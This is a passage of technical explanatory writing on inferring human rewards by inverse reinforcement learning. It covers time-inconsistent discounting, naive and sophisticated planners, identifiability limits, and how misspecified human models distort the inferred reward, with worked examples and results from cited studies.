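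Evidence other than behaviour can help show whether an inferred reward reflects a real motivation. In another experiment, Ke and colleagues analysed mice wandering in an empty arena while sensors recorded dopamine, a chemical involved in the brain's response to reward. The best model had five modes. Some were more common early on, and others became dominant later, as the mice slowed down and disengaged. The inferred rewards correlated with dopamine levels at 0.40 and 0.48 in two of the modes, and at between 0.04 and 0.27 in the other three. The two higher correlations give some support to reading those modes as real motivations. In the other three, it is much less clear whether the mice wanted something different or only behaved differently.

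## Short foresight and inconsistent impatience

The people in the previous section behaved differently over time because they tired, learned, formed habits or came to want something else. A person's choices can also change just because a reward has come closer, depending on how the person weighs later rewards against earlier ones.

### Three ways to discount the future

A discount function d(t) gives the weight of a reward that is t steps away. Almost all inverse reinforcement learning uses the exponential form.

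| Discounting | d(t) | Now | 2 days | 5 days | 7 days | 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential, γ = 0.9 | γᵗ | 1 | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.48 | 0.04 |
| Fixed horizon, n = 6 | 1 if t ≤ n, otherwise 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Hyperbolic, k = 1 | 1/(1 + kt) | 1 | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.13 | 0.03 |

Exponential weights shrink by the same fraction every day, whereas hyperbolic weights halve on the first day but lose only 3% between the thirtieth and the thirty-first. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) cites extensive behavioural research in which the hyperbolic form better describes people and other animals.

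With k = 1, a reward r delayed by D days has a value of r/(1 + D). Suppose someone can have 15 in seven days or 10 in five. The 15 has a value of 15/8 = 1.88 and the 10 has a value of 10/6 = 1.67, so they plan to wait for the 15. Five days later, the 10 is available immediately and the 15 is still two days away. The values are now 10 and 15/3 = 5, so they take the 10, even though the amounts and dates have not changed.

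No exponential discount factor fits both choices. In the first, the person compares 15γ⁷ with 10γ⁵. Dividing both by γ⁵ leaves 15γ² against 10, the same comparison the person faces five days later. Planning to wait requires γ to be above 0.816, and taking the 10 requires it to be below 0.816. Exponential discounting is the only kind that never produces a reversal, a result that Skalse and Abate trace back to 1955. A fixed horizon can produce a reversal in the opposite direction. With n = 6, the person at first prefers the 10 because the 15 is beyond the horizon, then switches to the 15 a day later when it falls within it.

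An observer who assumes exponential discounting and Boltzmann rationality can treat one of the choices as noise. Suppose the person makes the same two choices every time, and the observer knows the amounts but has to fit γ and β. No combination of γ and β gives both choices a probability above one half, and the best fits imply that the person is extremely impatient. With γ = 0.3 and β = 1, for example, the model assigns a probability of 99.98% to choosing the immediate 10 but only 49% to the earlier plan to wait, even though the person makes that plan every time.

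The observer could instead hold γ at 0.9 and change the reward. The 15 is then worth 12.15 when it is two days away, so taking the 10 is optimal only if it brings a bonus of at least 2.15. The bonus has to be for collecting a payout immediately, because a bonus for the 10 itself would also apply to the earlier choice and make the 10 at least as good there. An assistant that relied on this reward would arrange immediate payouts for someone who, when asked five days ahead, always prefers to wait.

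### Naive, sophisticated and resolute planners

How people respond to such reversals depends on whether they foresee them and whether they can stick to a plan. In an example from Skalse and Abate, a person can buy a gym membership (reward −1) or go home (reward 0). A member can then exercise (reward −16) and enjoy the benefits one step later (reward 30), or go home without exercising. With hyperbolic discounting and k = 1, the full plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1 at the start, which is better than going home. Once the person has the membership, however, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so going home is better.

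A resolute planner sticks to the plan that looked best at the start, so they buy the membership and exercise. A naive planner makes the plan that looks best from where they are now and assumes they will follow it, so they buy the membership but then go home without exercising. A sophisticated planner correctly predicts that they would not exercise, so they go home instead of buying the membership. Skalse and Abate prove that all three behave identically and optimally when discounting is exponential.

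Sophisticated planners can still behave suboptimally. *Planning Problems for Sophisticated Agents with Present Bias* (2016) explains that they are realistic about what they will do later but still give extra weight to the present. The paper also points to extensive evidence that both naive and sophisticated reasoning are common, so an observer can't safely assume either one.

The exponential model doesn't predict the naive gym member's behaviour. It predicts that the person will buy the membership and exercise if γ is above about 0.59, and go straight home if γ is lower. An observer who assumes the behaviour is optimal, and who knows that going home has a reward of 0, must conclude that the person doesn't mind paying for a membership they never use. The sophisticated planner also misleads the observer, but the error is harder to notice because they behave exactly like someone who doesn't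 care about fitness. Resolute planners may act differently in the same state depending on how long ago they made their plan, so there may be no stationary policy that describes them.

### Inferring preferences from giving in to temptation

An observer who allows for these kinds of planning can try to infer both what a person wants and which kind of planning they use. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) does this for simulated people looking for lunch on a small grid with a Vegetarian Cafe, a Noodle Shop and two branches of a Donut Store. Alice sets off along the shortest path to the cafe, but reaches a Donut Store on the way and goes in. Beth wants the same things but takes a longer route to the cafe that avoids the donuts.

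Alice's route is inefficient whatever she prefers, because the first donut branch was closer to where she started. But if she is a naive planner, an observer can infer quite a lot about her preferences from it. Suppose that k = 1, that a donut is worth 10, and that the two branches are four and five steps from the start and the cafe is seven. Alice heads for the cafe only if its value divided by 8 exceeds 10/5, so the cafe must be worth more than 16. When she reaches the second branch, the cafe is two steps away, and she takes the donut only if the cafe's value divided by 3 is less than 10, so the cafe must be worth between 16 and 30. An exponential discounter would never walk past one branch to reach an identical one further on, so an observer who assumes exponential discounting must treat her route as noise or suppose that she likes the second branch better.

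In the model that Evans and colleagues used, the probability of an action is proportional to exp(β · EU), where

EU(s, a, d) = U(s, a)/(1 + kd) + expected value of EU(s′, a′, d + 1)

Here U is the reward of taking action a in state s, and d is how far ahead that action is. The two kinds of planner differ only in how they predict the next action, a′. A naive planner uses the delay d + 1, as if they would still weigh the options as they do today. A sophisticated planner uses a delay of 0, because that is how they will weigh the options when the time comes to choose.

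The observer starts by assigning equal probability to every person in a grid of possible people. Each has rewards, beliefs about which restaurants are open, values of k and β, and a type (naive, sophisticated or without discounting). The observer then computes the exact probability of each person given the route. Every restaurant has one reward on arrival and another a step later, so the model can represent food that is tempting at first and disappointing afterwards. For Alice's route, the inferred explanations were that her choices were very noisy or that she was naive. For Beth's route, if the Noodle Shop was closed, they also included the possibility that she was heading there without knowing it was closed.

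Evans and colleagues then showed the observer three lunch choices by the same person, who ate donuts twice and went to the cafe once by Beth's route. The observer assigned a 59% probability to the person preferring the cafe. A version of the model without time inconsistency inferred a preference for donuts and had to explain the cafe visit as noise. The 59% probability would be higher if the observer started out thinking that very noisy choices were less likely.

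Evans and colleagues checked whether these inferences were sensible by asking people to make the same ones. Of 50 people who saw the three lunches, 54% thought the person preferred the cafe, with a margin of error of 7 percentage points. That is close to the observer's 59%, but also compatible with an even split. Most clearly, people did not simply assume that someone prefers whatever they choose most often.

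In another experiment, 120 people saw Alice's or Beth's route after two earlier lunches that suggested a preference for the cafe. They rated giving in to temptation, or avoiding it, as the most plausible explanation. When 71 other people saw a route without those earlier lunches and wrote their own explanations, they more often mentioned mistaken beliefs or a preference for one donut branch. The observer's three most likely explanations matched theirs. This agreement shows that the model captures how people interpret each other, but not that the interpretations are correct, because the experiments included no real preferences to check them against. Evans and colleagues call finding a better standard than human judgement a priority.

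### What unlimited data leave open

The observer saw only three lunches, so its uncertainty is not surprising. Skalse and Abate ask how much of the reward an observer could identify with unlimited data and full knowledge of how the person discounts. They build three versions of Boltzmann rationality by replacing its long-run action value Q with a resolute, naive or sophisticated one. For naive and sophisticated planners, they prove that two rewards produce the same behaviour exactly when their Q-values differ by a number Φ(s) that depends only on the state.

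This resembles the potential shaping from the commuter example, and for any choice of Φ there is a reward that differs from the true one in this way. The remaining ambiguity didn't affect planning on the same map when the person discounted exponentially, but it can change the best plan even there when they discount hyperbolically. We can see why in the gym example by subtracting 30 from the reward of everything the person can do at the gym and adding 15 to the reward of buying the membership.

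| | Original reward | Altered reward |
|---|---|---|
| Buying the membership | −1 | 14 |
| Exercising | −16 | −46 |
| Enjoying the benefits | 30 | 30 |
| Going home from the gym | 0 | −30 |
| Going home at the start | 0 | 0 |
| Value of buying and exercising, hyperbolic | 1 | 1 |
| Value of buying and going home, hyperbolic | −1 | −1 |
| Advantage of exercising once at the gym, hyperbolic | −1 | −1 |
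| Value of buying and exercising, γ = 0.9 | 8.9 | −3.1 |

A hyperbolic discounter with k = 1 gives a reward one step away half its full weight, so the 15 gained now cancels the 30 lost later. The discounter therefore behaves identically under both rewards, including how often they make each mistake. A patient planner with γ = 0.9 counts the later loss as 27, which outweighs the 15 gained now. This planner's best plan is to join the gym and exercise under the original reward, but to stay at home under the altered one.

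Skalse and Abate prove that this happens in any environment where tasks end after a limited number of steps and at least one action affects which state comes next. For every reward, there is another that produces the same behaviour but has a different optimal policy under exponential discounting with γ. The only exception is when γ equals the weight the person gives to a reward one step away, which is 0.5 here, and even then some environments have the same problem. So an observer who wants to help an impatient person cannot work out from behaviour alone what a patient version of them would do.

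An observer can avoid the difficulty by planning with the person's own discount function, but will reproduce the wasted gym membership if the person is naive. The alternative is to use other knowledge. In the gym example, knowing that going home is worth the same from either place would rule out the altered reward. The theorems allow every possible reward function, so an observer with good reason to consider only a few may still succeed.

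*Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* (2022) presents a method that takes the reward as given and infers a person's discount function from when they switch from one action to another. An experimenter who pays participants known amounts could use this method, but an observer trying to find out what someone values could not, because the observer doesn't know the reward.

### A small test of the standard method

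These theorems assume that the observer knows how the person discounts. Standard methods assume exponential discounting or none, and few studies have directly tested how well they work on hyperbolic discounters. In the bachelor's thesis *Investigating Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Human Behavior* (Delft University of Technology), Zatezalo (2023) ran the maximum-entropy method on simulated people in a 6 × 6 grid with a small, a medium and a big reward. Some discounted exponentially, and others were naive or sophisticated hyperbolic discounters. All moved at random 20% of the time.

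Zatezalo compared each biased person's paths with those of an optimal planner that used the recovered reward, and measured the percentage of points that lay close together.

| Simulated person | Highest similarity | Lowest similarity reported |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential, γ from 0.2 to 0.9 | 44.7% (γ = 0.9) | 20.7% (γ = 0.7 and 0.8) |
| Sophisticated, k from 0.02 to 0.2 | 42.6% (k = 0.02) | 30.6% (k = 0.2) |
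| Naive, k from 0.02 to 0.2 | 39% (k = 0.02) | 24.7% (k = 0.1) |

The method did somewhat worse with naive planners than with sophisticated ones, and both did worse as discounting became steeper. But the results for exponential discounters vary erratically without a clear explanation. The thesis also gives no similarity figure for an unbiased person, so it is hard to say how much of the mismatch comes from the bias. Points within about 2.3 cells of each other counted as close, which is generous on a grid this small. Even the supposedly optimal person ended at the small reward on 38% of trips and at the big one on only 46%. Zatezalo also warns that the simulated naive and sophisticated planners may not imitate real ones faithfully. The study is consistent with the theory but too rough to show how large the harm is.

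### Limited and changing foresight

People crossing a road or changing lanes have little time to plan, and may look only a few steps ahead. The short-sighted person in the earlier gridworld, who never considered the top reward, is a simple example. The observer can build the same limit into its model of the person. A 2015 method by MacGlashan and Littman does this by assuming that the person ignores rewards beyond a fixed horizon.

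A method can have a "horizon" without modelling a short-sighted person. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) introduces a method that models a traveller's choices as noisy for the first H steps, then assumes the best route all the way to the destination. Limiting the noisy part to H steps saves computation. Setting H to 1 gives Boltzmann rationality, and an unlimited H gives the maximum-entropy model. The choice of H made little difference to prediction in tests on a set of cities, where the method matched 50.3% of driving routes exactly, compared with 50.1% for the maximum-entropy model and 49.9% for Boltzmann rationality. The traveller takes the destination into account in all of these models, so the comparison doesn't show how far ahead drivers look.

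Another approach keeps exponential discounting but lets people differ in patience. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons*, Yao, Pan and colleagues (2024) infer one reward shared by several experts and a separate discount factor γ for each. The method is meant for cases such as doctors who share a goal but take patients off ventilators at different speeds. In three small simulated tasks with three experts each, they tested every combination of discount factors in steps of 0.01, and only the true combination allowed a shared reward that reproduced every expert's behaviour. With two experts in one of these tasks, every combination allowed such a reward, and about 40% of those rewards transferred badly to new tasks.

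Comparing people with different levels of patience can reveal both the reward and the discount factors, but the test used exact action probabilities, and real data would be less conclusive. One of Yao and colleagues' two algorithms ranked the experts correctly by patience but did not recover their true discount factors. The method also gives each expert a fixed discount factor γ, so it cannot represent someone who plans to wait and then gives in.

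A flexible discount factor also cannot account for every limit on planning. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) describes a simulated driver who pays too much attention to some objects and too little to others. Fitting the reward, noise level and discount factor together still failed to capture the driver's behaviour.

SC-AIRL, a method from November 2026, lets foresight vary from moment to moment. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, start from adversarial inverse reinforcement learning and fit a separate model to each participant. The model has one reward function and several policies, each with its own planning depth h. Training for each policy adds up the learned reward over h steps and relies on a learned estimate for anything later. A further network, the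 router, looks at the current state and decides how much weight each policy gets:

π(a | s) = Σ p(h | s) · πʰ(a | s), summed over the depths h

Kim and colleagues first train the reward and the policies with equal weights on every depth. They then freeze both and fit the router to the participant's recorded actions.

Kim and colleagues used recordings from two real-time tasks. In one, 52 participants had 30 seconds to cross a road with moving cars, and the policies had depths of 2, 3, 5 and 10 steps. In the other, 47 participants overtook cars on a three-lane highway, and the depths ranged from 12 to 24 steps, or 2.4 to 4.8 seconds. They tested the models on maps and traffic scenarios left out of training. Top-1 accuracy is how often participants took the action to which the model assigned the highest probability.

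| Model | Road crossing | Highway |
|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial method | 0.549 | 0.629 |
| One planning depth | 0.610 | 0.654 |
| Several depths, fixed mixture within each episode | 0.617 | 0.675 |
| SC-AIRL | 0.647 | 0.718 |
| Behaviour cloning | 0.689 | 0.794 |

SC-AIRL predicted better than the standard method in both tasks. Letting the mixture vary within an episode accounts for 3.0 percentage points of the improvement in the road crossing and 4.3 on the highway. The other changes account for the rest, and in the road crossing a model with a single depth already achieved most of that remainder.

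The inferred depths also correlated with questionnaire scores. In the road crossing, depth varied less between states for participants with higher anxiety scores (a correlation of −0.295, p = 0.033). On the highway, participants with higher motor impulsivity, a tendency to act without thinking, showed a larger increase in depth when close to the car ahead (0.290, p = 0.048). These links are tentative. When Kim and colleagues controlled for task score, the anxiety correlation weakened to −0.225 and was no longer significant, while the highway correlation rose to 0.423 (p = 0.003). Impulsivity showed no significant correlation in the road crossing, with or without this control. The highway measure was also unstable, since retraining the model ranked participants quite differently, with correlations of only about 0.2 between runs.

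Whether h measures foresight is also debatable. Kim and colleagues show that if the learned estimate of later rewards were exact, h would not affect, on average, which actions training favours. So h partly reflects how much a policy's training relied on that imperfect estimate. They suggest testing the foresight interpretation by putting participants under time pressure, which should shorten their planning.

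Better prediction is even weaker evidence that the reward is right. Behaviour cloning has no reward, yet it predicted participants' actions better than SC-AIRL in both tasks. SC-AIRL's learned rewards were also similar to those of the standard method, with average correlations of about 0.75 in the road crossing and 0.86 on the highway, so its improvement does not come from inferring very different preferences. The two methods could agree because both are right or because they share a mistake. Training also added a bonus or penalty from the task itself at the end of an episode, such as a penalty for a collision, so the policies did not learn from the inferred reward alone.

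The learned reward may still partly separate what participants wanted from how they planned. In the road-crossing task, Kim and colleagues compared ten kinds of situation, defined by whether the participant was on the road and how close the cars were. The reward favoured walking forward over standing still in all ten, although participants stood still more often than they walked forward in six. This fits the idea that they wanted to cross and waited only because of the cars, but the study had no independent measure of what they wanted. The comparison with the fixed mixture also suggests some separation, since the router improved accuracy there with no change to the reward. Kim and colleagues treat the reward as a description of each participant within one task, and do not claim that it is the true reward or that it would transfer elsewhere.

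## How far a wrong human model distorts the reward

No model of human behaviour will be exactly right, so it matters whether a slightly wrong model leads to a slightly wrong reward or a badly wrong one. Two groups have studied this for behavioural models in general, rather than for one bias at a time. Skalse and Abate find that inverse reinforcement learning is highly sensitive to errors in the model. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, argue that outside contrived cases, a more accurate model gives a more accurate reward. Their theorems do not contradict each other, because the two groups measure errors in the reward differently and make different assumptions about which rewards the person can have.

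### The best policy or the whole ranking

In their 2023 paper, Skalse and Abate judge the reward inferred from unlimited data by two standards. The weaker standard requires it to have the same optimal policies as the true reward, and the stricter one requires it to rank all policies in the same order as the true reward does. *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning* (2023), their summary of the work, explains that the weaker standard is enough if the learner can compute an optimal policy. In most complex environments it may be unable to, and then it needs a correct ranking to choose among the policies it can find.

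The exact-optimality model is not robust to any misspecification under either standard. In its most informative form, it assumes that the demonstrator takes every optimal action and no others, so the observer infers a reward that makes exactly the observed actions optimal. If the demonstrator did anything else, the inferred optimal policy is necessarily wrong. Even with a perfect demonstrator, the observer cannot learn how suboptimal policies compare with each other.

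Boltzmann rationality does better. To reproduce the demonstrator's policy π, the observer must infer long-run action values of the form

Q(s, a) = (1/β) · log π(a | s) + Φ(s)

where Φ(s) is the same for every action in a state. The most frequent action therefore always gets the highest value. It follows that the observer recovers the right optimal policies if the demonstrator takes the best action more often than any other in every state. (If several actions tie for best, they must also tie for most frequent.) The mistakes do not have to follow the exponential rule at all. Skalse and Abate prove that this condition is necessary as well as sufficient, given that the demonstrator takes every action at least occasionally.

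The full ranking is much harder to recover. Suppose the office machine now offers tea, coffee and water, which a worker values at 2, 1 and 0. The water button is the largest, so the worker gets tea 50% of the time, water 30% and coffee 20%. An observer who assumes β = 1 correctly infers that tea is best, but wrongly infers that water is better than coffee by log(0.3/0.2) = 0.41. When the tea runs out, an assistant that relies on this reward brings water instead of coffee. Skalse and Abate prove that the observer is guaranteed to get the full ranking right only if the demonstrator is Boltzmann-rational. The demonstrator's β can differ from the assumed one, because this only rescales the reward.

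The causal-entropy model also preserves the full ranking only when the error is in its noise level. Under the weaker standard, it tolerates less error than Boltzmann rationality does. For example, a traveller chooses between a single path and a fork leading to three equally good paths, each worth 0.5 more than the single one. If the traveller is Boltzmann-rational with β = 1, they take the fork 62% of the time. The causal-entropy model would predict 75% even if all four paths were equally good, because it counts the three paths behind the fork separately. An observer who uses that model therefore wrongly concludes that the single path is better by 0.6, even though the traveller chose the fork more often.

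### Wrong discount factors and wrong dynamics

None of the three standard models tolerates a wrong discount factor, even under the weaker standard, because of potential shaping. In the commuter example, one altered reward subtracts 36 for entering the Park and adds 40 for leaving it.

| Reward function | Home to Park | Park to Square | Direct, γ = 0.9 | Via Park, γ = 0.9 | Direct, γ = 0.95 | Via Park, γ = 0.95 |
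|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | −1 | −1 | 7.1 | 5.39 | 7.55 | 6.17 |
| Altered | −37 | 39 | 7.1 | 5.39 | 7.55 | 8.17 |

With γ = 0.9, the loss and the later gain cancel, so two commuters with these two rewards behave identically. An observer who wrongly assumes γ = 0.95 must therefore draw the same conclusion about both. But at γ = 0.95 the original reward favours the direct walk and the altered one favours the Park, so the conclusion is wrong for at least one commuter. Evaluating the inferred reward at γ = 0.9 does not help, because rewards that differ by shaping at γ = 0.95 predict the same behaviour under the observer's model but can favour different routes at γ = 0.9.

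The argument applies to any behavioural model in which shaping leaves behaviour unchanged, which includes most natural models with exponential discounting. It can fail when the observer knows a lot about the reward. For example, if only one move in the task carries any reward, the discount factor doesn't affect which policies are best, so using the wrong one may do no harm.

Errors about the dynamics cause the same problem. Skalse and Abate describe a grid with a slippery floor, where someone who tries to step right moves right, up-right or down-right with equal probability. Suppose one reward gives 1 for every rightward move, straight or diagonal, and another gives −1 for moving straight right and 2 for moving diagonally right. Both rewards reverse these signs for leftward moves. On the slippery floor, trying to step right earns an average of 1 under either reward, so the person behaves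 identically under both. An observer who thinks people always move exactly where they intend cannot tell which reward the person has. Yet on a floor without slipping, as the observer assumes, the first reward favours going right and the second favours going left.

Skalse and Abate found the result about discounting surprising, because researchers often choose the discount factor somewhat arbitrarily. In 2023 they nonetheless expected that a nearly correct discount factor would give a nearly correct ranking, but left that case for later work.

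### A demonstrator designed to mislead

Hong and colleagues describe the reward by parameters θ and measure reward error as the squared distance between the inferred and true parameters. They measure model error as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between what the demonstrator does and what the model predicts, and ask whether a small model error guarantees a small reward error.

Without further assumptions, a small error in the human model can cause a large error in the inferred reward. In one example, a person sets a dial between 0 and 1, and θ determines whether they like low settings (θ near 0) or high ones (θ near 1). The observer assumes the person is Boltzmann-rational. The person follows that model exactly, except that if they like very low settings, they are a billion times more likely than the model predicts to choose a setting within a minute distance of 1. If the observer sees the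 dial at 1, they infer that the person likes high settings. When the person actually likes low ones, the reward error is about as large as it can be.

The model error can still be tiny, because the region around 1 can be arbitrarily narrow. If the region is a trillionth wide, the person picks a setting inside it only about 3 times in 10,000, and the divergence is about 0.006. Hong and colleagues prove that such a demonstrator exists for any task with continuous actions, any recorded dataset and any permitted model error above zero. The inferred reward can be wrong by at least half the largest distance between any two candidate rewards.

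The theorem requires each recorded action to be the demonstrator's most likely one, but the data can still be unrepresentative. When actions are continuous, the most likely one can lie in a region the person almost never chooses. If the observer had watched this person set the dial a hundred times, nearly all the settings would have fallen outside that region. Hong and colleagues consider the construction unlikely to arise in practice, since it places the demonstrator's quirks at exactly the actions that ended up in the dataset.

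### When a small model error is safe

Their positive result assumes strong log-concavity. This means that the logarithm of each action's probability, viewed as a function of θ, curves downward everywhere by at least some positive amount c. Under this assumption, they prove that

expected squared reward error ≤ (2/c) × average policy divergence

where the divergence is an average over the states the demonstrator visits.

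With unlimited data, the observer picks the value θ̂ that minimizes D(θ), the average divergence between the observed behaviour and the model's predictions for θ. Because of the curvature, D at any other θ exceeds its minimum by at least (c/2)‖θ − θ̂‖². At the true θ, D equals the model error, so the squared distance from θ̂ to the true θ is at most 2/c times that error.

For the tea drinker from earlier, with β = 1, the curvature is the probability of tea times the probability of coffee. This is 0.25 for someone who is indifferent and approaches zero as the preference grows, so a positive c exists only if the size of the preference has a limit. If the worker's preference for tea, d, lies between −3 and 3, c is 0.045. The hurried worker gets tea 60% of the time when the model predicts 73%, which gives a divergence of 0.040. The bound then limits the error in d to 1.34, and the actual error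 is 0.59. For the worker misled by the labels, the divergence is 0.40 and the limit is 4.2. The actual error is 1.85, which is enough to reverse the preference. Because the bound applies to the squared error, reducing the divergence by a factor of 100 reduces the limit on the error by only a factor of 10.

Log-concavity can fail in very simple tasks. Hong and colleagues give an example on a 3 × 3 grid, where going up is worth the larger of θ and 10 − θ, and the best alternative is worth 6. Going up is the best choice if θ is below 4 or above 6, but not in between. Someone who nearly always goes up could therefore have a θ near either end of the range, 0 or 10, and both values explain the behavior equally well. A slight error in the human model can change which one the observer infers.

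Hong and colleagues also bound the policy divergence itself for two particular biases. For a person who discounts with γ* when the observer assumes γ̂, it is at most

2 × (number of actions) × (largest reward) × |γ̂ − γ*| / ((1 − γ̂)(1 − γ*))

The formula for wrong beliefs about the dynamics is similar. Both formulas are linear in the size of the bias, but their multipliers are very large. With five actions, a largest reward of 3, γ̂ = 0.98 and γ* = 0.9, as might occur in the gridworld described below, the discount-factor formula allows a divergence of 1,200. The squared reward error in that gridworld cannot exceed 4, so c would have to be above 600 for the combined bound to rule anything out. The theory shows that the error vanishes as the bias does, but it gives no useful estimate of the error for a bias of realistic size.

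### Tests on simulated and real people

The experiments give a better idea of the usual size of the error. In three 8 × 4 gridworlds, a simulated person could head for a goal worth 3 or stop at a nearer waypoint worth 1, while avoiding lava. Moves went in an unintended direction 30% of the time. The observer had to infer only the value of the goal, which it assumed was between 1 and 4. Some simulated people underestimated how often moves go astray and were too eager to reach the goal. Others discounted future rewards too steeply and favoured the waypoint. Hong and colleagues computed the behaviour exactly, so there was no sampling error. Policy divergence and reward error both increased with either bias, and a small divergence never came with a large reward error.

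Hong and colleagues found the same pattern in Lunar Lander with continuous controls, where the unknown was the landing pad's horizontal position. One group of simulated pilots misjudged how strongly the engines push the craft sideways. Another group was still learning the game, which the researchers imitated by stopping training early.

Finally, Hong and colleagues recorded ten people playing a version of the game with simpler controls. These players tended to misjudge gravity and crashed before moving far enough sideways, especially when the pad was off-centre. The researchers trained a single policy to imitate all ten players and treated it as the true human policy. The observer's model mixed this policy with a near-optimal one. The error in the inferred pad position fell as the human policy's share of the mixture rose.

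This last test makes improvement easier than it would be in practice. Each better model contained a larger share of the correct answer, whereas a researcher who adds one psychological effect at a time might not get closer to the truth. Every experiment also had only one unknown number, with a known range, so the comparison never included rewards that differ by shaping. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), in which Skalse and Abate bring together their results, acknowledges similar evidence from Chan and colleagues that reducing misspecification reduces the reward error.

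### What counts as a large error

In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), Skalse and Abate raise three objections to the bound of Hong and colleagues. The bound assumes that a single reward fits the data best, when usually many fit equally well. It relies on strong log-concavity without establishing when to expect it. It also measures error by the distance between parameters, which is a poor guide to whether a reward is safe to use. Hong and colleagues had listed versions of all three as limitations of their work.

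The three workers from the tea example, who all truly prefer tea by 1, illustrate the last objection.

| Worker | Inferred preference for tea | Error in the parameter | STARC distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes care | 2.94 | 1.94 | 0 |
| Usually in a hurry | 0.41 | 0.59 | 0 |
| Misled by the labels | −0.85 | 1.85 | 1 |

The parameter error is largest for the careful worker, yet an assistant that relies on the reward inferred from that worker always brings the right drink. The final column uses STARC, the distance that Skalse and Abate prefer. For each of the two rewards being compared, STARC considers all the rewards that differ from it only by shaping, or by moving reward between the random outcomes of an action without changing the average. It takes the one with the smallest Euclidean length and rescales it to length 1. The STARC distance is half the distance between the two results.

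A STARC distance of 0 means that two rewards rank all policies identically, and 1 means that they rank them in opposite orders. The distance is the sine of half the angle between the standardised rewards, so 0.5 corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees. The worker with the large water button has a distance of 0.47. A small distance guarantees that optimising one reward instead of the other loses little, as a share of the gap between the best and worst policies. If the distance is large, there is guaranteed to be some pair of policies where choosing by one reward instead of the other would lose a lot. Any other distance with both properties agrees with STARC up to constant factors.

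These guarantees hold for one environment and one discount factor. Hong and colleagues chose the parameter distance because people usually infer a reward to use it in a new environment, and an unfavourable environment can magnify any small difference between rewards. STARC also ignores scale by design, so it does not measure the error that earlier kept an assistant from fetching the hurried worker's tea. STARC is the better measure for an assistant that only chooses between drinks, but an assistant that must also decide whether the trip is worthwhile needs a small parameter error too.

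### Small errors in behaviour

Skalse and Abate use STARC to study demonstrators whose behaviour always stays very close to the model's predictions. They prove that the inferred reward is safe exactly when the model assigns clearly different behaviour to clearly different rewards. No continuous model, including Boltzmann rationality and the causal-entropy model, does this for every reward.

The simplest case is people who are nearly indifferent. With β = 1, someone who prefers tea by 0.02 picks it 50.5% of the time, and someone who prefers coffee by 0.02 picks tea 49.5% of the time. An error of one percentage point is enough to mistake one person for the other, though the STARC distance between their rewards is 1. Skalse and Abate concede that this case alone is not very worrying, since a person with almost no preferences is unlikely. But their theorem still holds if every reward must have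 the same fixed size, because a reward can contain large amounts that cancel, like the gains and losses at the Park, and still express only a faint preference.

The theorem does not cover an observer who knows that, once the cancelling amounts are removed, the real preferences are neither very weak nor extremely strong. If the worker is certain to prefer one drink by at least 0.5, they will pick it at least 62% of the time, and only an error of more than 12 percentage points could reverse the conclusion. Limits of this kind also ensure that small enough errors in behaviour do little harm in longer tasks. This protection depends on how much the observer can safely assume about the person before watching them.

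The 2024 paper also shows that the earlier hope about a nearly correct discount factor fails in the worst case. However close the assumed factor is to the true one, for some true rewards the STARC distance to the inferred reward is at least 0.5 or arbitrarily close to it. The same is true of nearly correct dynamics. This seems to contradict Hong and colleagues, whose bound on the effect of myopia shrinks to zero as the two discount factors approach each other.

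The commuter example shows how both can be right. Suppose the commuter discounts with γ = 0.9, is indifferent to the Park and chooses between routes by the Boltzmann rule. If the observer assumes γ = 0.95 but knows every reward except the Park bonus, it infers that the commuter slightly dislikes the Park, by 0.33. If it assumes γ = 0.901, the error is only 0.006. Hong and colleagues analyse this situation, with few unknowns and no room for shaping.

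If the observer allows every possible reward, it can no longer exclude ones like the altered reward in the table. But as the discount factors approach each other, the reward needed to reverse the routes becomes more extreme. The amount for leaving the Park has to be about 28 at a discount factor of 0.95, and about 1,700 at 0.901, with a loss of over 1,500 for entering. Few people would consider that a plausible reward for a commuter, but a single such reward is enough to break robustness as Skalse and Abate define it. They suggest limiting the analysis to plausible rewards, but warn that this works only if the true reward is among them.

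Skalse and Abate's result therefore has little bearing on ordinary tasks when the discount factor is wrong by a thousandth. It matters more for larger errors, and they note that published estimates of how people discount vary widely. It also matters for flexible rewards, such as neural networks, which can represent gains and losses that cancel out even when nobody intended them to. Hong and colleagues' evidence is most reassuring when someone has already narrowed the problem to a few meaningful numbers.

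### Mistakes that a nearby reward explains

Villin and colleagues give a different kind of guarantee, which assumes that the demonstrator behaves exactly as the causal-entropy model predicts, but for a slightly wrong reward. The same wrong reward must explain the demonstrator's behaviour in every environment where the observer watches them. This could describe a person who is slightly mistaken about the aim of the task. The loss from planning with the inferred reward then has two parts. One comes from limited data and shrinks as demonstrations accumulate. The other is proportional to the demonstrator's suboptimality gap under the true reward and remains however many demonstrations there are.

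So the learner performs about as well as the person it watched, including in other environments from the set. This resembles Abbeel and Ng's guarantee for imitation, except that here the inferred reward itself transfers to other dynamics. However, more data will not let the learner overcome the demonstrator's mistake.

Villin and colleagues also bound the loss from a wrong rationality coefficient, β. The bound grows with the square of the mismatch, so twice the mismatch allows four times the loss. A wrong β rescales the reward, which changes its weight relative to the bonus for randomness that they add to the return, as the causal-entropy model does. Without that bonus, the rescaling would leave the ranking of policies intact.

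The guarantee covers only very small mistakes. How close the two rewards must be depends on the task's length and the noise level. With the values Villin and colleagues use in their experiments, including trajectories of 100 steps, the two weight vectors must be within about 0.000005 of each other, although each can have a length of up to 1. Real demonstrators will rarely be that close, and a worker who reads the labels correctly in one kitchen and wrongly in another does not fit the assumption.

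### Options the person never had

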